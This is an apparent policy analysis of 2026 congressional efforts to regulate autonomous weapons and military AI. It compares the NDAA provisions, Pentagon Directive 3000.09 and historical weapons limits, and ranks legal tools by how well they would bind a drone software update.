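The NDAA's usual reliability failed in 2026, at least for several months, for reasons unrelated to AI.

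On July 14 the Senate voted on whether to end debate and take up its bill, a step that requires 60 votes. Democrats, whose own leaders had written the AI rules, blocked it in protest at the war with Iran. House Democrats voted against their chamber's version for the same reason. Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said that supporting anything in defense meant "de facto supporting this war with no end in sight". The House still passed its bill on July 22, by 216 to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

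The House had also agreed to attach the SAVE America Act, a bill requiring stricter voter identification, to the NDAA before sending it to the Senate. Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until the voting bill reached his desk, and Senate Republican leaders had said they did not have the votes for it. The attachment gave Democrats a second reason to oppose the NDAA.

On July 23, Senate leaders withdrew the motion to take up the bill, then made it again four days later (BillTrack50, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026; LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's version. Until the full Senate took up the bill, senators could not offer floor amendments to toughen the AI rules or deny money for a particular weapon.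 The defense appropriations bill, the other natural place to deny money, was still a committee draft in mid-November.

On November 12 Democrats were trying to remove the defense bill's measure on developing weapons technology with Israel, according to *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026). As of early December no compromise text appears to be public. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses, as the Markey bill on nuclear launch did two years earlier.

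At the end of September, without waiting for Congress, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the Pentagon's drone efforts together. A memo two months later set deadlines for organizing the command, with the goal that it begin operating by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Senate's bill would permit a similar command, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, so the two branches agree on building the organization but have not agreed on its rules.

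### What is law, and what is not

Existing law requires only reports to Congress on autonomous weapons, and it only states a policy on AI in nuclear launch. No statute requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before the military uses it, sets a minimum level of human judgment, or prohibits AI from launching a nuclear weapon.

The senior reviews and the standard of human judgment are Pentagon policy, which binds the department until the department changes it. NSPM-11 is a presidential order that Trump or a later president could withdraw. The rules in the six Senate bills, the Beyer–Barrett bill and the two versions of the NDAA are still proposals. A committee has approved section 1647 and the House has passed section 1524, but neither has legal force.

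### Should Congress act now?

The best argument for a statute is that the people restricted by the current limits can change them. Landmine policy changed with nearly every president after Congress abandoned its own rule in 1998, and NSPM-11 showed that a president can reopen the directive with one signature. Beyer made the moral case that "No machine should ever be given the power to decide to kill" on its own. A coalition of faith leaders had asked Congress in April to require meaningful human control over AI-enabled weapons. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October, urged Congress to put such limits in this year's NDAA.

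Supporters also have a good argument for passing a law soon. In 1998 the Joint Chiefs defeated the landmine halt by calculating how many troops they would need without the mines. A new command with its own budget and war plans will soon be able to make a similar calculation about autonomous drones.

Public opinion helps the supporters somewhat less than they suggest. Americans for Responsible Innovation reported that 75 percent of Americans think decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment and not be left entirely to AI. Few people would want to leave those decisions entirely to AI, and the Pentagon could say that its current directive already satisfies the 75 percent.

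The administration and others who oppose strict limits worry most about falling behind. A senior defense official told Reuters that overly strict limits in AI contracts could "threaten military missions", according to the radio station WCBM. The official argued that the Pentagon needs flexible access to AI to keep up with China, Russia and changes in drone warfare. The concern has a practical basis. If a military requires a human to approve each drone attack, an enemy can block that approval by jamming the radio link, and the military may lose every drone that is jammed. Missiles arriving in large numbers can also leave too little time for someone to approve each shot, which is why the directive exempts many defensive weapons from senior review.

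A second objection is that Congress would fix its definitions before anyone has settled them. Just Security, in its July article on the Pentagon's definitions, found no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition in the Office of Senator Schiff's *HALO Act Text* (2026), for example, covers a weapon that, once activated, "can identify, select, or engage targets" without further human involvement. Because of the word "or", a homing missile that a pilot fires at one chosen aircraft seems to qualify, since it engages the target by itself. Schiff's bill is also meant to regulate semi-autonomous weapons, so the breadth may be deliberate, but a ban that borrowed the definition would cover weapons that air forces have used for decades.

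Opponents of a ban can also argue that machines may become better than people at telling soldiers from civilians, and that a rule keeping people in the decision could then lead to more civilian deaths. The drafters took this seriously and made both Slotkin's waiver and the Coons–Reed exemption depend on whether the weapon performs better than the alternative. The Senate committee left Slotkin's waiver out.

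Supporters of the Senate text have a good answer to the fear of falling behind, because the text does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires the Pentagon to test them in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, which a commander who expects to fight China would want anyway. The fear is a much stronger objection to Gillibrand's bill, under which a weapon could wait months for a vote in a Congress that struggled to pass its defense bill.

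Jamming is a harder objection for supporters to dismiss, because a drone that has lost its signal cannot receive an order to stop. The definition in section 1647 might allow for this, since it requires that a commander be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" an attack, and a time limit set before launch is arguably a way to terminate it. But the Arms Control Association reads the text as also requiring supervision by operators and adequate monitoring data, which a jammed drone could not provide. Negotiators should settle this question first rather than leave it to the Pentagon's lawyers.

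Other critics think the Senate text does too little. The Arms Control Association says the text largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and has less specific protections against domestic surveillance than other Democratic bills. Just Security mainly objects that no bill specifies how much time, information or independence an operator needs. Someone who approves hundreds of the software's proposals in a shift may satisfy a rule about human judgment without exercising much. Airwars counted 17,000 American and Israeli targets in Iran over 40 days, a pace it called "near unprecedented in modern conflict". None of the bills limits the pace of attacks or systematically requires the Pentagon to assess likely civilian harm before deploying an AI system.

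The Pentagon would reply that speed wins wars, and that software mapping where civilians live could make strikes both faster and more careful. Just Security accepts that AI may help commanders in this way. But someone has to check whether it does, and the Pentagon has cut the staff who investigate civilian harm. The Arms Control Association notes that this year's Pentagon request would also cut by two-thirds the budget of the office that would test autonomous weapons under section 1647.

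Supporters of the Senate text can answer these critics more convincingly than they can answer the Pentagon. The biggest weakness in the existing reporting laws is that they depend on a senior review the department could abolish, and the Senate text would fix this by making the review a legal duty. The repository of failures and the records of how weapons chose their targets would also give investigators evidence they now lack. Republicans might not have agreed to include a bill with stricter rules in the committee's base text.

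The critics are still right about the most important gap at present. The Senate's strictest ban covers only weapons that attack without appropriate human judgment, so it would not cover the decision-support software that helped choose targets in Iran. Negotiators could narrow that gap by applying the Senate's requirements on records, testing and training to the wider range of software described in the House's section 1524.

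## Each tool applied to an autonomous weapon

The four questions give a mixed picture of what Congress has tried since 1969.

| Limit | Did conduct change? | Because of the law? | Did it last? | Did officials get around it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on open-air nerve-gas tests, 1969 | Yes, the tests stopped | Probably, with help from the sheep scandal | Yes | Not as far as anyone knows |
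| No money to produce binary nerve gas, FY1983–85 | Yes | Yes | Three years | No |
| Order to destroy the chemical stockpile, 1985 | Yes, by 2023 | Largely | Yes | No, but the work ended 29 years late |
| Bombing cutoff in Cambodia, 1973 | Yes, on the set date | Yes | Yes | Ford ignored it once, in 1975 |
| Boland II on Nicaragua, 1984 | The CIA stopped and White House staff took over | Yes, for the CIA | Two years | Yes, with outside money |
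| Anti-satellite test ban, 1985 | Yes | Yes | Until the missile program ended | No |
| Nuclear test limits, 1992 | Yes | Partly | The ban ended in 1998 but the restraint continued | No |
| Ban on low-yield warhead research, 1993 | Unclear | Unclear | Ten years | Not as far as anyone knows |
| Operational testing law, 1983 | Sometimes | Partly | Yes, with a much smaller office since 2025 | Yes, through early batches and fast-track programs |
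| Landmine export ban, 1992 | There was little trade to stop | Partly | For decades | Biden made an exception for Ukraine |
| Halt on landmine use, 1996 | No | No | Congress repealed it before it began | Nobody needed to |
| Army manual for interrogators, 2005 | Yes, in the military | Partly | Yes | The CIA was outside it until 2009 |
| Ban on moving Guantánamo prisoners to the U.S., 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
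| Data-mining ban, 2003 | The office closed and some research moved | Yes | Probably one year | Perhaps, under a secret exception |
| Civilian casualty reports, 2017 | Not visibly | No | Yes, with extensions | Reports came late |

The limits that changed conduct tended to share some of these conditions. Outsiders could see or count what Congress was limiting, such as bombers, nuclear explosions or shell canisters. The program had its own budget line, so Congress could refuse the money without stopping much else. Congress usually acted before troops had the weapon, and the military often did not want it very much. Someone outside the program, such as GAO, was checking.

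No case met every condition. For example, the bombing of Cambodia was already under way, and the president wanted it to continue. Weak demand is the most troublesome condition, because a limit that nobody opposes is poor evidence that limits work, and Congress cannot create weak demand by passing a law.

Attack drones with autonomous software meet almost none of these conditions. Anyone can see a drone, but not whether a person or a program chose its target. The Pentagon's FY2026 request spread autonomy funding across 348 budget lines (Sherman, 2025). Troops already have the drones, and the Pentagon wants more. Its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group received $225.9 million in FY2026, and the request for FY2027 was up to $54.6 billion (DefenseScoop, 2026), apparently the largest one-year increase for any defense program or office (Bloomberg Government, 2026). Many in Congress want more drones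 too. The Senate Armed Services Committee would authorize over $1 billion extra for uncrewed vessels.

### One drone, one update

Suppose an infantry battalion has several hundred small attack drones. An operator watching the video marks a vehicle, and the drone flies into it, staying on target even if the radio link fails. Under Directive 3000.09, the drone is semi-autonomous because a person selected the vehicle, so it needed no senior review.

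The manufacturer sends a software update that lets the operator draw a box on a map, set a time limit and launch the drone, which then searches the box and attacks whatever it classifies as a tank. The update makes the drone an autonomous weapon without changing its airframe, warhead, contract or budget line.

Letting software, rather than an operator, choose the final target is a small technical step. According to Just Security, operators still chose the final targets for the drones that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025, but the software could already identify and rank targets and adjust the flight path after losing the signal. Earlier that year, Russia had deployed a drone that could reportedly do all of this, including choosing the final target, without an operator.

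The change can also happen over several updates, with no single one clearly making the weapon autonomous. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. An update that let the drones hunt for the tanks one by one could be seen as a better way to attack the group the operator selected. The next update might widen the search area, and a third might stop checking whether a tank belonged to the original formation.

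A definition based on hardware will therefore miss the change. A better one would cover any change in software, settings, training or orders that lets a weapon attack a target no operator selected. Settings and orders belong in the definition because some drones, such as Anduril's Altius, could reportedly become autonomous without new code.

### Bans on development and use

A clause barring money "to develop an autonomous weapon" would probably not cover the update. The manufacturer's engineers wrote it, perhaps at the company's expense, and the Pentagon may receive it under a support contract paid for from a maintenance account. In Pentagon usage, "formal development" begins at Milestone B, which a patch to a finished drone never goes through.

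Better drafting only partly solves this, because the same software recognizes tanks for the drone and highlights them on the operator's screen. A company could finish nearly all of the software as an aid to the operator and leave the last step as a setting. Banning the recognition software as well would take a useful tool away from the operators Congress wants to keep in charge.

Adding the words "buy, install or enable" would close most of the gap, since soldiers on government pay would have to load the update. A breach would violate the Antideficiency Act. The program office and the company would know about it, but an auditor might see only a payment for software support.

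A ban on use fits the software update better, because it applies however the software arrived. Someone breaks the law the first time a drone attacks a tank that nobody selected. The violation would be hard to prove, because the wreckage looks the same whether or not a person selected the target, and the attack destroys the drone's record unless the drone transmitted the data first.

A jammed drone can't transmit. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favors limits, calls the loss of communications the strongest military argument for autonomy, but adds that mistakes are also most dangerous then because nobody can recall the weapon.

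The group proposes a milder rule on use, which would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacked. Commanders could waive the rule, and fast-reacting defensive weapons would be exempt. Operators would notice at once if an update removed the five-second delay. But the rule would not help when the drone is out of contact, and the commander who wants the new mode could waive it.

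A ban on use without its own enforcement provision leaves punishment to the chain of command that launched the drones. Congress could instead bar spending on such attacks, but the money unlawfully spent on one might amount to only a single soldier's pay for an afternoon.

### Certifications, tests and reviews

Suppose the law barred money for the drone until the defense secretary certified that it made no more targeting errors than trained operators. If the certificate covered the drone by name, it would remain valid after the update. If it covered one version of the software, every patch would void it, even one that only corrected the battery display, and the secretary's staff would soon be approving patches in bulk. Congress could avoid both problems by having the secretary certify the drone's limits, meaning the kinds of targets, the search area, the time allowed and who selects the target.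 Only a change to one of these would require a new certificate.

The 1990 certification on nerve-gas canisters held because GAO counted deliveries. Targeting errors can also be counted if someone outside the program runs the trials and keeps the results.

Americans for Responsible Innovation would require AI systems to meet standards for robustness, verification and human oversight before the Pentagon awards a contract. The company would have to document the system's training data and the known ways it fails. The group reasons that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. A software update can also make those conditions worse, and it would arrive under a contract the Pentagon signed years earlier. The rule would cover the update only if a major change counted as a new award.

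A missing certificate would block future purchases but let troops keep the drones they already had. It would still constrain the military because one-way attack drones are used up like ammunition. A battalion that uses hundreds in a month soon needs more, whereas the Army could have kept its landmines in storage for decades without buying another.

Current law on operational testing would probably not require a test of the update. The law applies to major programs moving beyond small early production batches, and a cheap drone may never qualify as one. Congress could extend the law to any change in who selects the target. Units could keep using the old version during the trials, so a delay would set them back less than it would with a new weapon.

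The trials would have to take place in several environments. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would not perform well on images of Russia or Germany. Such a model can give wrong answers with high confidence, so the operator may get no warning.

It is also unclear who would run the trials. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Senate's FY2027 defense authorization bill would create a four-star command for drones. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes legislation, the bill would make that commander the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems. The bill would also have the Pentagon's independent testing office test autonomous weapons, so negotiators would need to settle whose findings count. If the drone command tested its own drones, it would bring back the conflict of interest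 that the independent office was meant to remove. Even if the update failed an honest test, the result would not legally block it.

Directive 3000.09 already formally covers the update, because a drone with a new mode for selecting targets loses its exemption from review. If Congress wrote the review into law, using the new mode would be illegal until three senior officials had approved it.

But the service would still be the first to decide whether the update needed a review. In the case of the scattered tanks, an officer could honestly conclude that the drones were still attacking the group the operator chose.

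A review requirement by itself also has no set penalty. Congress could reuse the clause it applied to Guantánamo transfers and bar spending on fielding or using a weapon "except in accordance with" the review. It would have to limit the Pentagon's power to rewrite the review too, as it did for the Army manual in 2015.

### Notices, incident reports and crimes

Congress would almost certainly not learn of the update from the required waiver notices, because a service that still calls the drone semi-autonomous would see no need for a waiver. If the service did get one, the committees might not learn of it until 30 days later, after the battalion had used all its drones. The law sets no penalty for a late notice.

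An incident report would be filed only if something went wrong, and it would identify the cause only if investigators recorded which software the drone was running. No report would be filed when a drone destroyed a real tank that nobody had selected. Congress could instead require a record of every attack on a target that no operator selected. GAO could compare those records with the number of drones the unit had used. A drone that lost its link would leave a gap in the records, but the gaps would at least show how often drones lost their links.

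Congress could also make it a crime to use or enable the new mode without approval, as it did with chemical weapons in 1998. That law punishes people who act "knowingly", and anyone who handles sarin knows what it is. But the soldier who accepted the drone's update may have thought it fixed a bug. That soldier could blame the officer who approved the search area, the engineers who wrote the code, or the official in Washington who decided that the drone was still semi-autonomous, and each of them could blame someone else.

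The Justice Department would have to bring any criminal case, and its legal opinions protected CIA interrogators who relied on them. A narrower crime, such as falsifying a certificate or an attack record, would be easier to prove. Charges of that kind produced the Iran–Contra convictions.

### Targeting software and nuclear launch

Decision-support systems get updates too. If an update to a targeting program raises the number of buildings it proposes from 200 a day to 1,000, a law about weapons may not apply, because no weapon has changed and a person still approves each strike.

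A minimum decision time would apply, but five seconds is too short for anyone to find out whether a building is a school. For the first 1,000 targets of the Iran war, a five-second minimum would have taken a total of 83 minutes of one officer's time, which the Pentagon could easily accept.

Nuclear launch is easier to regulate in most respects because there would be one system, a small group of engineers and no good reason for a surprise update.

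| Tool | Software that proposes targets | AI in nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on development money | Would also stop useful intelligence tools | The best fit, since auditors would have years to find the contracts |
| Ban on use | Hard to define, because a person approves each strike | Clear, but Congress would learn of a breach after the launch |
| Certification | Workable for error rates and time spent on each target | Workable as a yearly statement that no such system exists |
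| Operational test | Workable, since testers can rerun past cases | Testers could simulate an attack but not a real crisis |
| Directive 3000.09 in law | Needs wider wording, as in the House bill | May not cover launch-control software |
| Waiver notice | Probably nothing to waive | Probably nothing to waive |
| Incident report | Useful if the software stores what it proposed | Useful for false alarms only |
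| Criminal penalty | Blame would probably fall on the approving officer | Credible, because few people could commit one clear act |

### Drone money outside the yearly acts

Much of the money for drones now comes, or is supposed to come, from outside the yearly appropriations acts.

In July 2025 Congress gave the Pentagon $156.2 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority. Officials call this money "mandatory" and money from yearly spending laws "discretionary". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Funding in the 2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) reports that the Pentagon can commit the $156.2 billion until September 30, 2029. A clause in a yearly spending law that covers only "funds appropriated in this act" would not affect the mandatory money.

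The reconciliation money also came with less supervision. No committee report tied it to particular budget lines. Drafts of the bill would have required the Pentagon to report how it planned to divide the money, but the Senate's parliamentarian reportedly advised that parts of the requirement broke the Byrd Rule, which keeps matters unrelated to the budget out of reconciliation bills. Congress dropped the requirement except for military construction. A rule about who selects a drone's targets would probably meet the same objection, so Congress can fund drones through reconciliation much more easily than it can limit them that way.

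For FY2026, the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* (2025) lists more than $4.3 billion for uncrewed or autonomous systems, not counting weapons for shooting down drones. About two-thirds of that is for vessels on or under the water. The list also includes $678 million for uncrewed Air Force jets that would fly alongside fighters. Defense One (2025) calculated that reconciliation raised the jets' prototype budget from $111 million to $789.4 million. Another $145 million was for artificial intelligence in one-way attack drones and naval systems, which could pay for the update.

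It is hard to say what share of all autonomy funding this was. The Pentagon put its FY2026 plans for autonomy at $13.4 billion, including $1.7 billion for systems on the water, according to Breaking Defense. But the reconciliation list includes $2 billion for uncrewed surface vessels alone, so the two counts must use different categories or cover different money.

The FY2027 request relied on reconciliation far more heavily. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) shows $53.6 billion in mandatory money for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and $1 billion in discretionary money, which puts about 98 percent outside the yearly acts. Not all of it would buy attack drones. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides it this way:

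| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems for air, sea and land | 16.9 |
| Defending against drones | 14.4 |
| Logistics for autonomous forces | 13.5 |
| Software that lets systems work together | 4.5 |
| Training and personnel | 4.3 |

The same document requests another $46 billion in mandatory money for computing infrastructure for AI, which decision-support software could use.

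None of the FY2027 mandatory money will exist unless Congress passes another reconciliation law. *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reports that Senate appropriators were already doubtful in June. Their November draft of the yearly defense bill would move nearly $69 billion that the administration wanted as mandatory money into the yearly act, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. The draft would provide $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them, including an additional $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. The House Appropriations Committee would give the group $1 billion.

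The Senate summary's passage on drones lists sums and purposes but no condition on autonomy. The Senate Appropriations Committee says it is moving the money to keep funding steady, noting that nearly a year after the 2025 reconciliation law passed, the Pentagon had committed only half of what it received. The move would also put more drone money under whatever limits Congress writes each year. Because the committee spreads its drone money across the services, a limit would have to name the activity, not just the group.

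Wording matters as much for smaller restrictions. Section 837 of the Senate's authorization bill would withhold some of the group's money until the Pentagon delivered reports that earlier laws required. If that clause covers only the yearly funds, it can affect at most $1 billion of a $54.6 billion request. The Cambodia ban of late 1973 has better wording because it applied to funds "heretofore or hereafter appropriated". Such a clause could still cover whatever remains of the 2025 money.

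Congress will at least find it easier to know whom to question, because in July Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*).

### Which tools would bind

For the drone, and assuming that Congress drafts each tool carefully and covers every source of money, the order from most to least likely to bind would be roughly this:

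| Rank | Tool | Reason | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Certification of error rates that outsiders measure | The Pentagon needs new money whenever it replaces drones it has used | Whoever sets the test conditions can shape the result |
| 2 | Directive 3000.09 in law, with no money for weapons that skip review | The rules already cover a change in who selects targets | The service decides whether an update needs review |
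| 3 | Operational test before the new mode reaches troops | A bad result gives the defense secretary a reason to refuse | The Pentagon can go ahead anyway, and the testing office is short of staff |
| 4 | Ban on development money | Strong against a new system | Weak against a patch to an old one |
| 5 | Ban on use | Covers the exact act | Commanders would fight it, and a jammed drone leaves little evidence |
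| 6 | Criminal penalty | Officers would want written approval first | Prosecutors would struggle to show who knew what |
| 7 | Incident report | Gives auditors facts to work with | Misses attacks that go well |
| 8 | Waiver notice | Already law | A weapon that skips review needs no waiver |

The certification ranks first, narrowly ahead of the review, because the secretary would have to vouch for a number that others could check, while the review depends on whether human judgment was "appropriate". The development ban would rank first for nuclear launch but near the bottom for decision-support software.

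A serious objection to this ranking is that the top three tools would not stop a machine from choosing whom to kill. They only set conditions, and a drone that met them could select its own targets for as long as the Pentagon wished. Anyone who thinks that choice is wrong at any error rate would rank the bans first. The Cambodia cutoff shows that a ban can end a military operation a president badly wants to continue.

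But in 1973 a funding deadline and a weakened president helped opponents of the bombing. The Pentagon now wants autonomous systems so much that it has requested about 240 times as much for one office as that office received the year before. A ban on use passed under these conditions would probably be undone, as the landmine halt was. A disaster could build support for a lasting ban, as the sheep deaths in Skull Valley built support for limits on nerve gas.
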